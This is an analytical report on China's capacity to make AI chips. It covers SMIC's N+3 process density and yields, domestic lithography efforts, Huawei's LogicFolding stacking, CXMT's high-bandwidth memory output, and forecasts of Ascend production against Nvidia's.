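The MATCH Act would also stop ASML from servicing machines already installed in these companies' factories, which may be the bill's most serious provision for SMIC. A ban on new sales limits how fast a factory can grow but leaves its existing machines running. Lithography machines need spare parts and regular adjustment, so without ASML's help SMIC could gradually lose capacity it has now.

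### SMIC's N+3 process

SMIC's most advanced process in production is N+3, the third version of its 7 nm technology. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory published a much more detailed study in June 2026. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compared the Kirin with a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on its N6 process, which uses EUV.

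SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, about 5 percent more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. These figures come from the size of two common circuit blocks, so they describe the density each process can achieve rather than the average over a whole chip. Chip designers arrange transistors in rows of small cells. The transistors' gates are 57 nm apart in both processes, but SMIC's cells are 228 nm tall and TSMC's are 240 nm, which accounts for the entire difference in density.

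SMIC reached that cell height partly by placing an electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the transistor. TSMC puts it to one side in N6, which takes more room. Both companies also use two fins per transistor, which saves space but reduces the current each transistor can deliver. TSMC offers a second set of cells with three fins for the parts of a chip that have to be fast. The laboratory found only two-fin cells in the Kirin.

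The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is below the limit of double patterning, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning. N6 has a pitch of about 40 nm and needs only double patterning. The difficulty of SMIC's approach is visible in the Kirin's wires, whose widths alternate between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm, and whose trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in coarser layers.

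That 32.5 nm pitch is smaller than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's newest laptop chips, which Intel makes on its much more advanced 18A process. STEEL Team and colleagues call the comparison cherry-picked. Intel has moved the wires that carry power to the back of the wafer, leaving more room on the front, so it doesn't need to pack the remaining wires as tightly.

The laboratory concludes that N+3 is behind N6 in cost and maturity, despite their similar density. This is a reasonable inference from the number of extra steps, but the laboratory doesn't give a cost per wafer. A teardown also can't show the yield, because only chips that worked reach the shops.

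The evidence on efficiency comes from phones. In a standard integer test, Apple's low-power processor core does 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Apple's chips use newer TSMC processes and better core designs, so N+3 accounts for only part of that gap. When Huawei moved from the older N+2 process to N+3, its smallest cores became 45 percent more efficient at integer work, but its medium ones became 7 percent less efficient.

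Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+3 for both the Ascend 950 and the 960. Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's N3P, with about twice the density:

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Uses EUV | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | Yes | In production |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | No | In production |
| SMIC N+4 | 137.8 | No | SemiAnalysis projection |
| SMIC N+5 | 163.6 | No | SemiAnalysis projection |
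| TSMC N3P | 224 | Yes | In production |

The Ascend 950 has about 800 square millimetres of logic silicon. At the densities in the table, that area could hold around 90 billion transistors on N+3 and 180 billion on N3P. Huawei can make up the difference by adding silicon, but that uses more of SMIC's wafers.

SMIC still has some room to improve. For SMIC's N+4 process, the laboratory assumes cells 198 nm tall and gates 54 nm apart, which would raise density by about 22 percent. At least one more wiring layer would then need quadruple patterning. N+5 would require moving some of the wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done, and SMIC would have to develop several new production steps to do this. Epoch AI expects SMIC to introduce both processes over the next five years, but TSMC is also improving, and Epoch AI thinks TSMC's best process will stay about twice as dense as SMIC's.

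### What flaws do to large dies

Since the yield of a die of area A is roughly e^(−DA), Epoch AI's phone chip example implies a value for D, the density of flaws. If 70 percent of dies with an area of 1.37 square centimetres work, then

D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26 flaws per square centimetre

The 70 percent is an assumption, and older estimates for the Ascend dies themselves are lower, from 5 to 20 percent. TrendForce estimates about 20 percent for SMIC's processes beyond N+2, though not for a particular die. If the range of 5 to 20 percent applies to the 910C's dies of 665 square millimetres, D is between 0.24 and 0.45. The table shows the yields these values of D imply for other die sizes.

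| Die area | D = 0.24 | D = 0.26 (Epoch AI's example) | D = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 72% | 70% | 54% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 38% | 35% | 17% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 20% | 18% | 5% |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum) | 14% | 12% | 3% |

Epoch AI's assumption therefore fits the more favourable estimates for Ascend. In every column, the 950's smaller dies waste much less silicon than the 910C's, and Huawei gains proportionally more from them when SMIC's process has more flaws. Moving from 665 to 400 square millimetres almost doubles the share of silicon that ends up in working dies at the lowest flaw density, from 20 to 38 percent, and more than triples it at the highest, from 5 to 17 percent.

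Multi-patterning lowers yields because each added step introduces some defects. If the extra steps for a denser process raised the defect density D by a fifth, from 0.26 to 0.31, the yield would drop from 35 to 29 percent for a 400-square-millimetre die and from 12 to 8 percent for an 800-square-millimetre die. SMIC would lose a third of its good dies at the larger size. Nvidia's very large dies would therefore be a poor choice for Huawei even if it had the design.

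The formula probably underestimates how many large dies are usable. It assumes that any flaw ruins a die, but dies with a faulty core can still go into Huawei's slower models. Flaws also tend to cluster on the wafer, which leaves more dies intact than random scattering would.

### Lithography machines made in China

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion machines. A day later, a Reuters source identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company, which has no website, in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion). It has taken over teams from China's established lithography company, SMEE, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. SMIC had been testing one of Yuliangsheng's machines since September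 2025.

"Mass production" overstates Aishengna's plan to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expected to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027. If both companies meet their plans, Aishengna's output in 2027 will be about an eighth of ASML's.

The quality of the machines is more uncertain than their number. Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's, and JP Morgan analysts said a production machine has to stay accurate over thousands of wafers. The first machines were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT by the end of 2026, but qualifying them for production could take many months. Some critical parts still come from Japan.

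The account relies entirely on unnamed sources, two for The Information and one for Reuters. But the reports agree and include unflattering details, such as delays at Chinese suppliers, which makes them more believable than an official announcement would be.

In June the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, predicted that Chinese immersion lithography would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026), gives a later date of 2038 for the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm. These dates look too pessimistic if the first machines work well, but building a few machines is very different from running a 7 nm factory on them. James also notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive resist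 that immersion machines need, so a factory with Chinese machines would still have to import it.

Aishengna's machines may be useful sooner as a backup. If the MATCH Act passed and ASML's machines began to fail, SMIC could use mediocre Chinese machines for coarser layers and keep its best foreign machines for the finest.

China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a working prototype. It had made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

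In October a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source that it said had 90 percent Chinese components. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's production machines use several hundred watts. A weaker source takes longer to deliver the dose of light the resist needs, so a layer that takes 15 seconds to expose at 300 watts would take five minutes at 15 watts.

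The light source is also only one part of the machine. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, the rest of the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with extremely smooth mirrors. Langdao Silex's timeline of three to five years covers only the light source. Experts doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years, according to the Korea Herald article *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

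One of the experts Jo interviewed, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises such prototypes to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. Ahn recalls a similar stir a few years ago over a Chinese machine using the same kind of light as ASML's DUV machines, but has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Another expert, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Either motive could exist whether or not the technology works, but both are reasons to wait for printed wafers before revising the forecasts.

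### LogicFolding

Huawei is also trying to get around the barrier by stacking logic dies on top of each other. He Tingbo, the head of its chip division, announced the technique, called LogicFolding, on 25 May 2026. Huawei aims to match 1.4 nm chips by 2031 without using EUV. TSMC plans to mass-produce chips at that level in 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), which puts the present gap at about five years. If both companies kept to their dates, the gap would shrink to three years.

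LogicFolding divides a block of circuits between two dies and bonds the dies face to face. The bond joins tiny copper pads on one die to those on the other without solder, which allows far more connections than the solder joints in high-bandwidth memory. A signal that would have crossed the die on a long wire can take a short vertical route instead. Long wires also need booster circuits, so shortening them saves space and power.

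The first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, is already on sale. *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (TechNode, 2026) reports that it launched on 7 September in a folding phone. It is also in the Mate 90 Pro Max, which Huawei introduced on 1 October. The cheapest Mate 90 model uses the Kirin 9030, which SemiAnalysis had already found to be an ordinary chip with one layer of logic. Huawei's marketing makes it easy to overestimate how widely the company uses chip folding. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) describes every phone in the series as having a chip based on the Tau Scaling Law, Huawei's broader theory of reducing delays.

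A laboratory working for the video channel Geekerwan cut open the new Kirin. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that SMIC appears to have made the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on N+2, though neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed this. About 80,000 vertical channels pass through the lower die to connect the chip to its base, and the space around them takes up about 8 percent of that die's usable area.

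It is unclear how much logic Huawei has stacked. In the fastest core, most of the circuits that do the calculations are on the upper die, with their fast local memory, or cache, directly below. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and circuits for moving data on and off the chip. AMD has sold processors with cache on a separate layer for years. Huawei's version goes further, since every major block spans both dies and the connections are denser, but it still falls short of splitting the logic itself evenly between the two dies.

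Huawei reports that transistor density rose by 54 percent and top clock speed by 13 percent over the Kirin 9030. Epoch AI gives a 41 percent reduction in power, while techsoda, in *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, gives a 41 percent improvement in power efficiency, which would reduce the power needed for the same work by only 29 percent.

Huawei's density figures are hard to compare with other companies' because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. It also seems to count more generously, since it gives the single-layer Kirin 9030 a density of 155 million transistors per square millimetre, while SemiAnalysis measured about 113 million for the same process. Adjusting for that difference lowers the new chip's density from 238 million to about 174 million, so two layers from SMIC still have fewer transistors in the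 same footprint than a single layer of TSMC's N3P.

The same adjustment lowers Huawei's 2031 target from 400 million to about 295 million, the figure STEEL Team and colleagues use. They get 460 million when they apply Huawei's way of counting layers to a 2026 AMD chip that stacks one advanced TSMC die on another.

Huawei hasn't explained how it will reach its 2031 target. Its roadmap rises slowly from 238 million in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two layers at 155 million each would total only 310 million, so Huawei would need a third layer, a denser SMIC process or perhaps some EUV.

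Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in several generations of phone chips before bringing it to AI chips with the Ascend 990, around 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly stack logic too, on a TSMC process about twice as dense as SMIC's is likely to be by then.

Huawei has good reasons to start with phones. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip uses hundreds, and heat from the inner layer has to escape through the rest of the stack. Bonding whole wafers together also lowers yield, because both dies in a pair have to work. At the flaw density in Epoch AI's example, 49 percent of phone-sized pairs would work, but only 12 percent of pairs the size of the Ascend 950's dies and under 2 percent at 800 square millimetres. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid most of that loss, but placing them one by one is slower.

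Equipment is less of an obstacle in bonding dies than in lithography. According to Epoch AI, American export controls don't cover most die-bonding machines, and the memory maker YMTC already uses similar bonds in its products. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Those machines have other uses, so the increase is only weak evidence that Chinese companies are preparing to stack logic dies in volume.

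Stacking doesn't give SMIC any more transistors per wafer, however. A two-layer chip needs about twice as much silicon as a single-layer chip of the same size, and every extra die has to come from the same scarce production lines. LogicFolding could make each Ascend much faster, but Huawei would have to make fewer of them unless SMIC's yields or capacity improve.

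## Making high-bandwidth memory

China can make logic dies for far more AI chips than it has memory for. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that, with unlimited high-bandwidth memory (HBM), China's advanced logic factories could support more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 300,000. Huawei would need all the advanced capacity to reach the larger number, and other designers need some of it too. But even a fifth of that capacity would support three times as many chips as the memory would.

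### Why logic dies wait for memory

To write one token for one user, a chip has to read the whole model from memory, which is 35 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Nvidia's B300, which can read 8 terabytes per second, takes about 4.4 milliseconds to do this. The calculation takes about a hundredth of a millisecond, so the logic dies are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Serving many users at once keeps the dies busier, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

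Ordinary memory would be much slower. A server processor with twelve standard memory modules can read about 0.6 terabytes per second, so each token would take almost 60 milliseconds.

HBM gets most of its speed from the number of its connections. A standard module sends data over 64 of them, while a stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300, has 1,024. If each carries 9.2 gigabits per second, the stack delivers

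1,024 × 9.2 / 8 ≈ 1,180 gigabytes per second

The next generation, HBM4, doubles the number of connections to 2,048 (Sean, 2026, *HBM3E vs HBM4*). A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the stacks sit on the interposer.

### How a stack is made, and where stacks fail

HBM starts out as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. Turning DRAM dies into a stack takes several more steps:

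1. Etching machines cut thousands of narrow holes into each die, and other machines line the holes and fill them with copper. These vertical wires are called through-silicon vias.
2. The factory glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds down its back until the silicon is only about 50 micrometres thick, less than the width of most human hairs.
3. Cutting machines separate the wafer into dies, which the factory tests.
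4. A bonding machine places the dies on top of each other and joins them with tiny solder bumps. At the bottom is a base die, which passes data between the stack and the logic dies.
5. The factory fills the gaps with resin and tests the finished stack.

A bad layer usually ruins the whole stack because manufacturers can't remove it. If each layer has a 98 percent chance of success, 85 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 78 percent of twelve-layer ones.

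Two people familiar with the plans of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, told Reuters that only 20 to 30 percent of the company's HBM3E is usable, compared with around 70 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix (Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026)). If both companies get the same number of dies from a wafer, CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each usable stack.

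HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a minor source, gives the only available breakdown of CXMT's losses. Its wording is rather muddled, but it appears to give yields of 30 percent for making the dies and 70 percent for stacking them. Multiplying the two gives 21 percent, which fits Reuters' range. CXMT would then be losing more in making the dies than in stacking them, although it already makes ordinary DRAM in huge quantities. The reason may be that a die can be good enough for a laptop but too slow for HBM3E.

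A stacking yield of 70 percent with eight layers means each layer succeeds about 96 percent of the time. At that rate, the yield with twelve layers would be only 59 percent. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

Export controls hinder this work less than they hinder lithography, because Chinese companies have more ways around them. The United States restricts the via-etching machines of America's Lam Research, but Epoch AI lists those of Japan's Tokyo Electron as unrestricted. Machines for cutting wafers and gluing them to carriers are also freely available. SemiAnalysis reports restrictions on the newer South Korean bonding machines used for HBM3, but says older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024.

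CXMT can outsource some of the steps. The Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for vias and stacking, steps that the leading foreign memory makers do in-house. SemiAnalysis concludes that controls aimed only at CXMT would miss much of the supply chain.

### The ratio of 70 to 1

In its paper on Blackwell exports, IFP derives Fist's ratio of 70 to 1 from two forecasts made in 2025. TrendForce expected worldwide HBM shipments of 30 billion gigabits in 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make 2.2 million stacks. IFP assumed that each stack would hold 24 gigabytes. With 8 bits to a byte, CXMT's output would be

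2.2 million × 24 × 8 ≈ 0.42 billion gigabits

The rest of the world would make 30 − 0.42 = 29.58 billion gigabits, which is about 70 times as much.

The same method gives a ratio of 3,090 to 1 for 2025, when SemiAnalysis expected only 40,000 stacks from CXMT. The ratio changes greatly from year to year because Chinese production was starting from almost nothing. It also depends on how much memory each stack holds. If each held 16 gigabytes instead of 24, the ratio would be about 106 to 1.

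As a rough check, Epoch AI's later estimates imply a ratio between about 60 to 1 and 125 to 1, a range that includes the article's 70 to 1. The higher ratio is based on the estimated 0.24 billion gigabits of Chinese HBM that will end up in AI chips finished in 2026. The lower one is based on the wafers CXMT starts that year, which should yield about twice as much HBM because its output is rising so fast.

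However, the article's description of the ratio is misleading, because Tobin applied it to memory storage capacity in general, while IFP counted only HBM. China is much stronger in ordinary memory. CXMT took 9 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. By revenue, the rest of the world leads China by about 10 to 1. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to have just under 15 percent of world DRAM production in 2026, which would make the ratio about 6 to 1 by production.

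### Who makes HBM at the end of 2026

Three companies sell nearly all of the world's HBM. The table gives revenue shares from Counterpoint for HBM in the second quarter of 2026 and for all DRAM, including HBM, in the third quarter.

| Company | Country | HBM in late 2026 | Share of HBM revenue | Share of DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | South Korea | HBM3E and HBM4 | 50% | 29% |
| Samsung | South Korea | HBM3E and HBM4, with samples of HBM4E | 33% | 38% |
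| Micron | United States | HBM3E, moving to HBM4 | 18% | 21% |
| CXMT | China | HBM3E, starting limited production | Close to zero | 9% |
| XMC | China | Small quantities | Close to zero | Not listed |

SK Hynix began shipping mass-produced twelve-layer HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June, according to industry sources cited in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026). Customers have responded well to Samsung's HBM4, and Counterpoint expects Samsung to overtake SK Hynix as the largest HBM maker in 2027.

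Reports describe CXMT's progress differently. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* described HBM3E production in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called it risk production, in which a company runs wafers before it has finished proving the process, and put mass production in 2027. In late October, one of Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months. These accounts are compatible if CXMT is moving from samples to small commercial batches, with large volumes still to come.

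Reuters, again citing an unnamed source, reported that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. That may be just short of what Huawei needs. Its Ascend 950DT has four stacks with a total bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, or 1 terabyte per second per stack. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8 per stack and HBM3E about 1.2.

Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, will be harder to supply with memory. If it reaches its planned 288 gigabytes and 9.6 terabytes per second with eight stacks, each stack must hold 36 gigabytes and run at the full speed of HBM3E. CXMT would probably need twelve layers per stack to reach that capacity, and better performance than its samples have shown. Huawei could launch the chip with foreign memory, but then its supply would depend on smuggling.

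### The world shortage and CXMT's profits

Memory is in severely short supply. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) links the shortages across many industries to AI companies' demand for HBM. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue rose by 369 percent in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by only about 4 percent. Almost all of the increase therefore came from higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

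Forecasts for the next few months conflict. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. But TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter and prices, with HBM included, to rise by another 15 to 20 percent, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Han's sources may have meant the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, which now cover about half of all purchases.

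The shortage has made CXMT rich. Its revenue in the third quarter was 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times as much as a year earlier, and production costs were about a tenth of that revenue. The company listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July, and they closed at 49 yuan, up from an issue price of 8.66. That valued CXMT at more than 3.2 trillion yuan (about $470 billion), more than any other company listed in mainland China, according to Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026).

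CXMT can easily afford to expand, but it has little commercial reason to put HBM first. *Chinese chipmaker CXMT set to list in Shanghai* (Chen, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, CXMT cannot make enough memory for the Chinese market. When CXMT moves wafers to HBM, it gives up sales of ordinary DRAM at a gross margin of almost 90 percent, and most of the HBM stacks it makes don't work.

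CXMT does have reasons to make HBM. Chinese chip designers will pay a great deal for it, since stacks from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. The state also wants domestic AI chips, and the third phase of the Big Fund has put $2 billion into CXMT, according to SemiAnalysis. Even so, Epoch AI's figures, based on SemiAnalysis estimates, put HBM at less than 9 percent of CXMT's DRAM wafer capacity in 2026. China has plenty of DRAM wafers but not yet enough equipment and experience to turn them into HBM stacks.

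Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive.

### Where the memory in Huawei's chips comes from

Epoch AI reached its estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 by adding up the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column uses the same conversion to H100-equivalents as Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

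| Chips | Model | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| 430,000 | 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the controls of December 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| 240,000 | 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| 80,000 | 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM therefore goes into only 16 percent of the chips and provides 14 percent of the computing power, compared with 34 percent and 43 percent for foreign HBM.

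The table also shows why Huawei still makes the 910C. Most of the stockpile consists of 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older and slower generation. The 910C was designed for this memory, but the 950DT can't use it because even its smaller version needs four 24-gigabyte stacks of HBM3 or better.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. To replace the computing power of those 430,000 910Cs, Huawei would need about 670,000 more 950DTs, nearly three times as many as Chinese HBM can support this year.

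Some parts of this estimate are more reliable than others. The 750,000 figure comes from a report of Huawei's plans, while Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The total matches the Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million, but many other combinations of chips would add up to the same number.

The figure of 240,000 may also be too high. That many chips would need 960,000 good stacks. If finishing a chip takes five months from the start of memory production, CXMT and XMC must have started the wafers by July. CXMT started risk production of HBM3E only in August, so nearly all of these stacks would have to be HBM3 from earlier in the year. If CXMT made less HBM3 than SemiAnalysis predicted, Huawei will fall short of 240,000 unless it can smuggle in more memory.

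### One set of logic dies, two kinds of memory

Huawei responded to the shortage by giving the two versions of the Ascend 950 different memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR, the version for processing prompts, uses something like LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large volumes, though it may have designed a custom memory for Huawei.

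The 70-billion-parameter model shows why the split makes sense. Processing a 10,000-token prompt takes about 1,400 trillion operations, or 0.9 seconds on the 950PR card now on sale. The 950PR can read the whole model from memory in 0.02 seconds, so faster memory would hardly help at this stage. But writing an answer requires reading the whole model once for each token, which limits the 950PR to at most 46 tokens per second for one user. The 950DT, with two and a half times the bandwidth, could manage up to 114.

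In a data centre that uses both chips, the 950PR processes the prompt and sends its intermediate results to a 950DT, which generates the answer. This adds traffic between the chips and requires software to keep both kinds in use. If most customers ask short questions that need long answers, the 950PRs will be underused.

Because the two versions use the same logic dies, Huawei can have SMIC make the dies before it knows how much HBM it will get. The order of the launches fits this explanation too, since CXMT was making very little HBM when the 950PR went into production.

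In 2025, SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. It predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. If Epoch AI is right, the prediction holds for chips with HBM, of which Huawei will make 750,000, but the 950PR, which uses slower memory, will double total Ascend production. SemiAnalysis's criticism still applies to the 950PR when it is used to generate answers.

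Nvidia is also cutting back on memory. It is reconsidering the memory for its Rubin Ultra chip, and Samsung and SK Hynix aim to start shipping Nvidia HBM4 stacks with only eight layers in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

### The forecast to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's forecast compares Nvidia with the Huawei chips that Chinese HBM alone could support. It splits Nvidia's lead in computing power into two factors, which multiply to give the total:

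| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The 73 in this table comes from comparing two chip designers, unlike the article's 70, which comes from comparing China's HBM output with the rest of the world's.

In 2026 the shortage of memory accounts for most of Nvidia's lead over Huawei, and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips accounts for the rest. By 2028 the two factors are nearly equal, with memory still slightly larger. If the trend continues, chip performance will limit Huawei more than memory after 2028. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's.

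The forecast rests on these assumptions:

- CXMT's HBM production grows from 5,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.
- Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it.
- XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT, and all of it goes to Huawei.
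- Nvidia gets 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in the next two years.
- Yields at CXMT and XMC improve.
- Memory remains the bottleneck, so Huawei never runs short of logic dies or packaging.

CXMT would reach 30,000 wafers per month only in December 2026. Epoch AI allows five months for production, so July is the last month that counts toward chips finished in 2026, and on a steady climb CXMT would be at only about 20,000 wafers per month by then. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve months would therefore greatly overstate 2026 output. Treating the wafer figures as year-end rates and allowing for production time together cut Epoch AI's 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

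Some of Nvidia's growing advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory comes from Huawei's roadmap. The 950DT with 96 gigabytes does 1 petaflop at 8 bits, while the 960DT does 2 petaflops but has three times as much memory. The HBM in one 960DT could supply three of these 950DTs, which together would have 1.5 times the computing power. As long as HBM supply limits production, switching to the 960DT therefore lowers the total computing power Huawei can produce.

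Huawei could avoid part of this problem by making more chips with slower memory. Epoch AI saw no such plans in the company's roadmap, but the 960PR that Huawei announced in September 2026 has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, so it may well not use HBM. If so, the forecast for 2028, which leaves out such chips, would understate Huawei's output, especially for reading prompts.

For 2030, Epoch AI makes only a rough calculation, with deliberately generous inputs. It assumes that all Chinese companies together have capacity for 2 million DRAM wafers per month and use 30 percent of it for HBM. That would be 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If total DRAM capacity were instead 1.4 million wafers per month, as one outside estimate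 has it, the range would be about 8 to 13 million.

The calculation assumes that each Huawei chip in 2030 has 384 gigabytes of HBM. With less memory per chip, the same supply would be enough for more chips, but SMIC would have to make the extra logic dies.

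## Foreign-made parts inside Huawei's chips

A laboratory that opened several of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2025 found logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips China could have made without imports. The newer Ascend 950 probably has logic dies from SMIC, but no laboratory appears to have published a teardown of one.

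### How a teardown identifies a part's maker

Memory is fairly easy to trace because its makers mark it. STEEL Team and colleagues opened several packages of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which has its memory stacked on top. Some of the memory had Samsung's marking and a part number for a type Samsung has mass-produced since 2022. The memory in other packages, from the most expensive phone, had a CXMT part number and a code showing it was packaged in week 45 of 2025. They also X-rayed the CXMT memory and found that its die size was consistent with CXMT's known process.

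The markings on a logic die usually name its designer, not its foundry. To find the foundry, a laboratory cuts through the die and measures the transistors under an electron microscope. Rows of cells are slightly shorter in SMIC's N+3 process than in TSMC's N6, for example, and several such measurements together can identify a process. The Canadian company TechInsights traced the Kirin 9030 to SMIC in this way. Physical analysis was an important source of evidence because SMIC had not published a roadmap naming the process, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

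A photograph of a die taken from above is weaker evidence. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* described pictures of an Ascend 910B that SMIC had allegedly made. The die had fewer cores than the original Ascend 910 from TSMC, but that proves only that Huawei had changed the design, since either foundry could have made the new die.

A teardown also covers only the chips that the laboratory opened. Suppose it picks n chips at random and finds TSMC dies in all of them. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the share of all chips with SMIC dies could still be as high as

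1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 26 percent for ten chips. In practice the uncertainty is larger, because chips from one seller may all come from the same batch. Dies can also spend a year or more in storage before assembly, so a recently assembled chip may contain old parts, and the next batch may contain different ones.

### What laboratories found in the 910B and 910C

TechInsights analysed the 910B in 2024. On 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C, which it released only to subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the main findings public on 3 October. TSMC had made the logic dies, and multiple samples contained parts from TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix. According to GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC and SK Hynix'*, the memory was HBM2E, an older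 generation.

The 910C is two 910B dies in one package, so Huawei could use the same stock of dies for both models. TSMC told Bloomberg that the 910C's dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not newer ones, and that it had since stopped making and shipping them. It also said it follows all export rules and has not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

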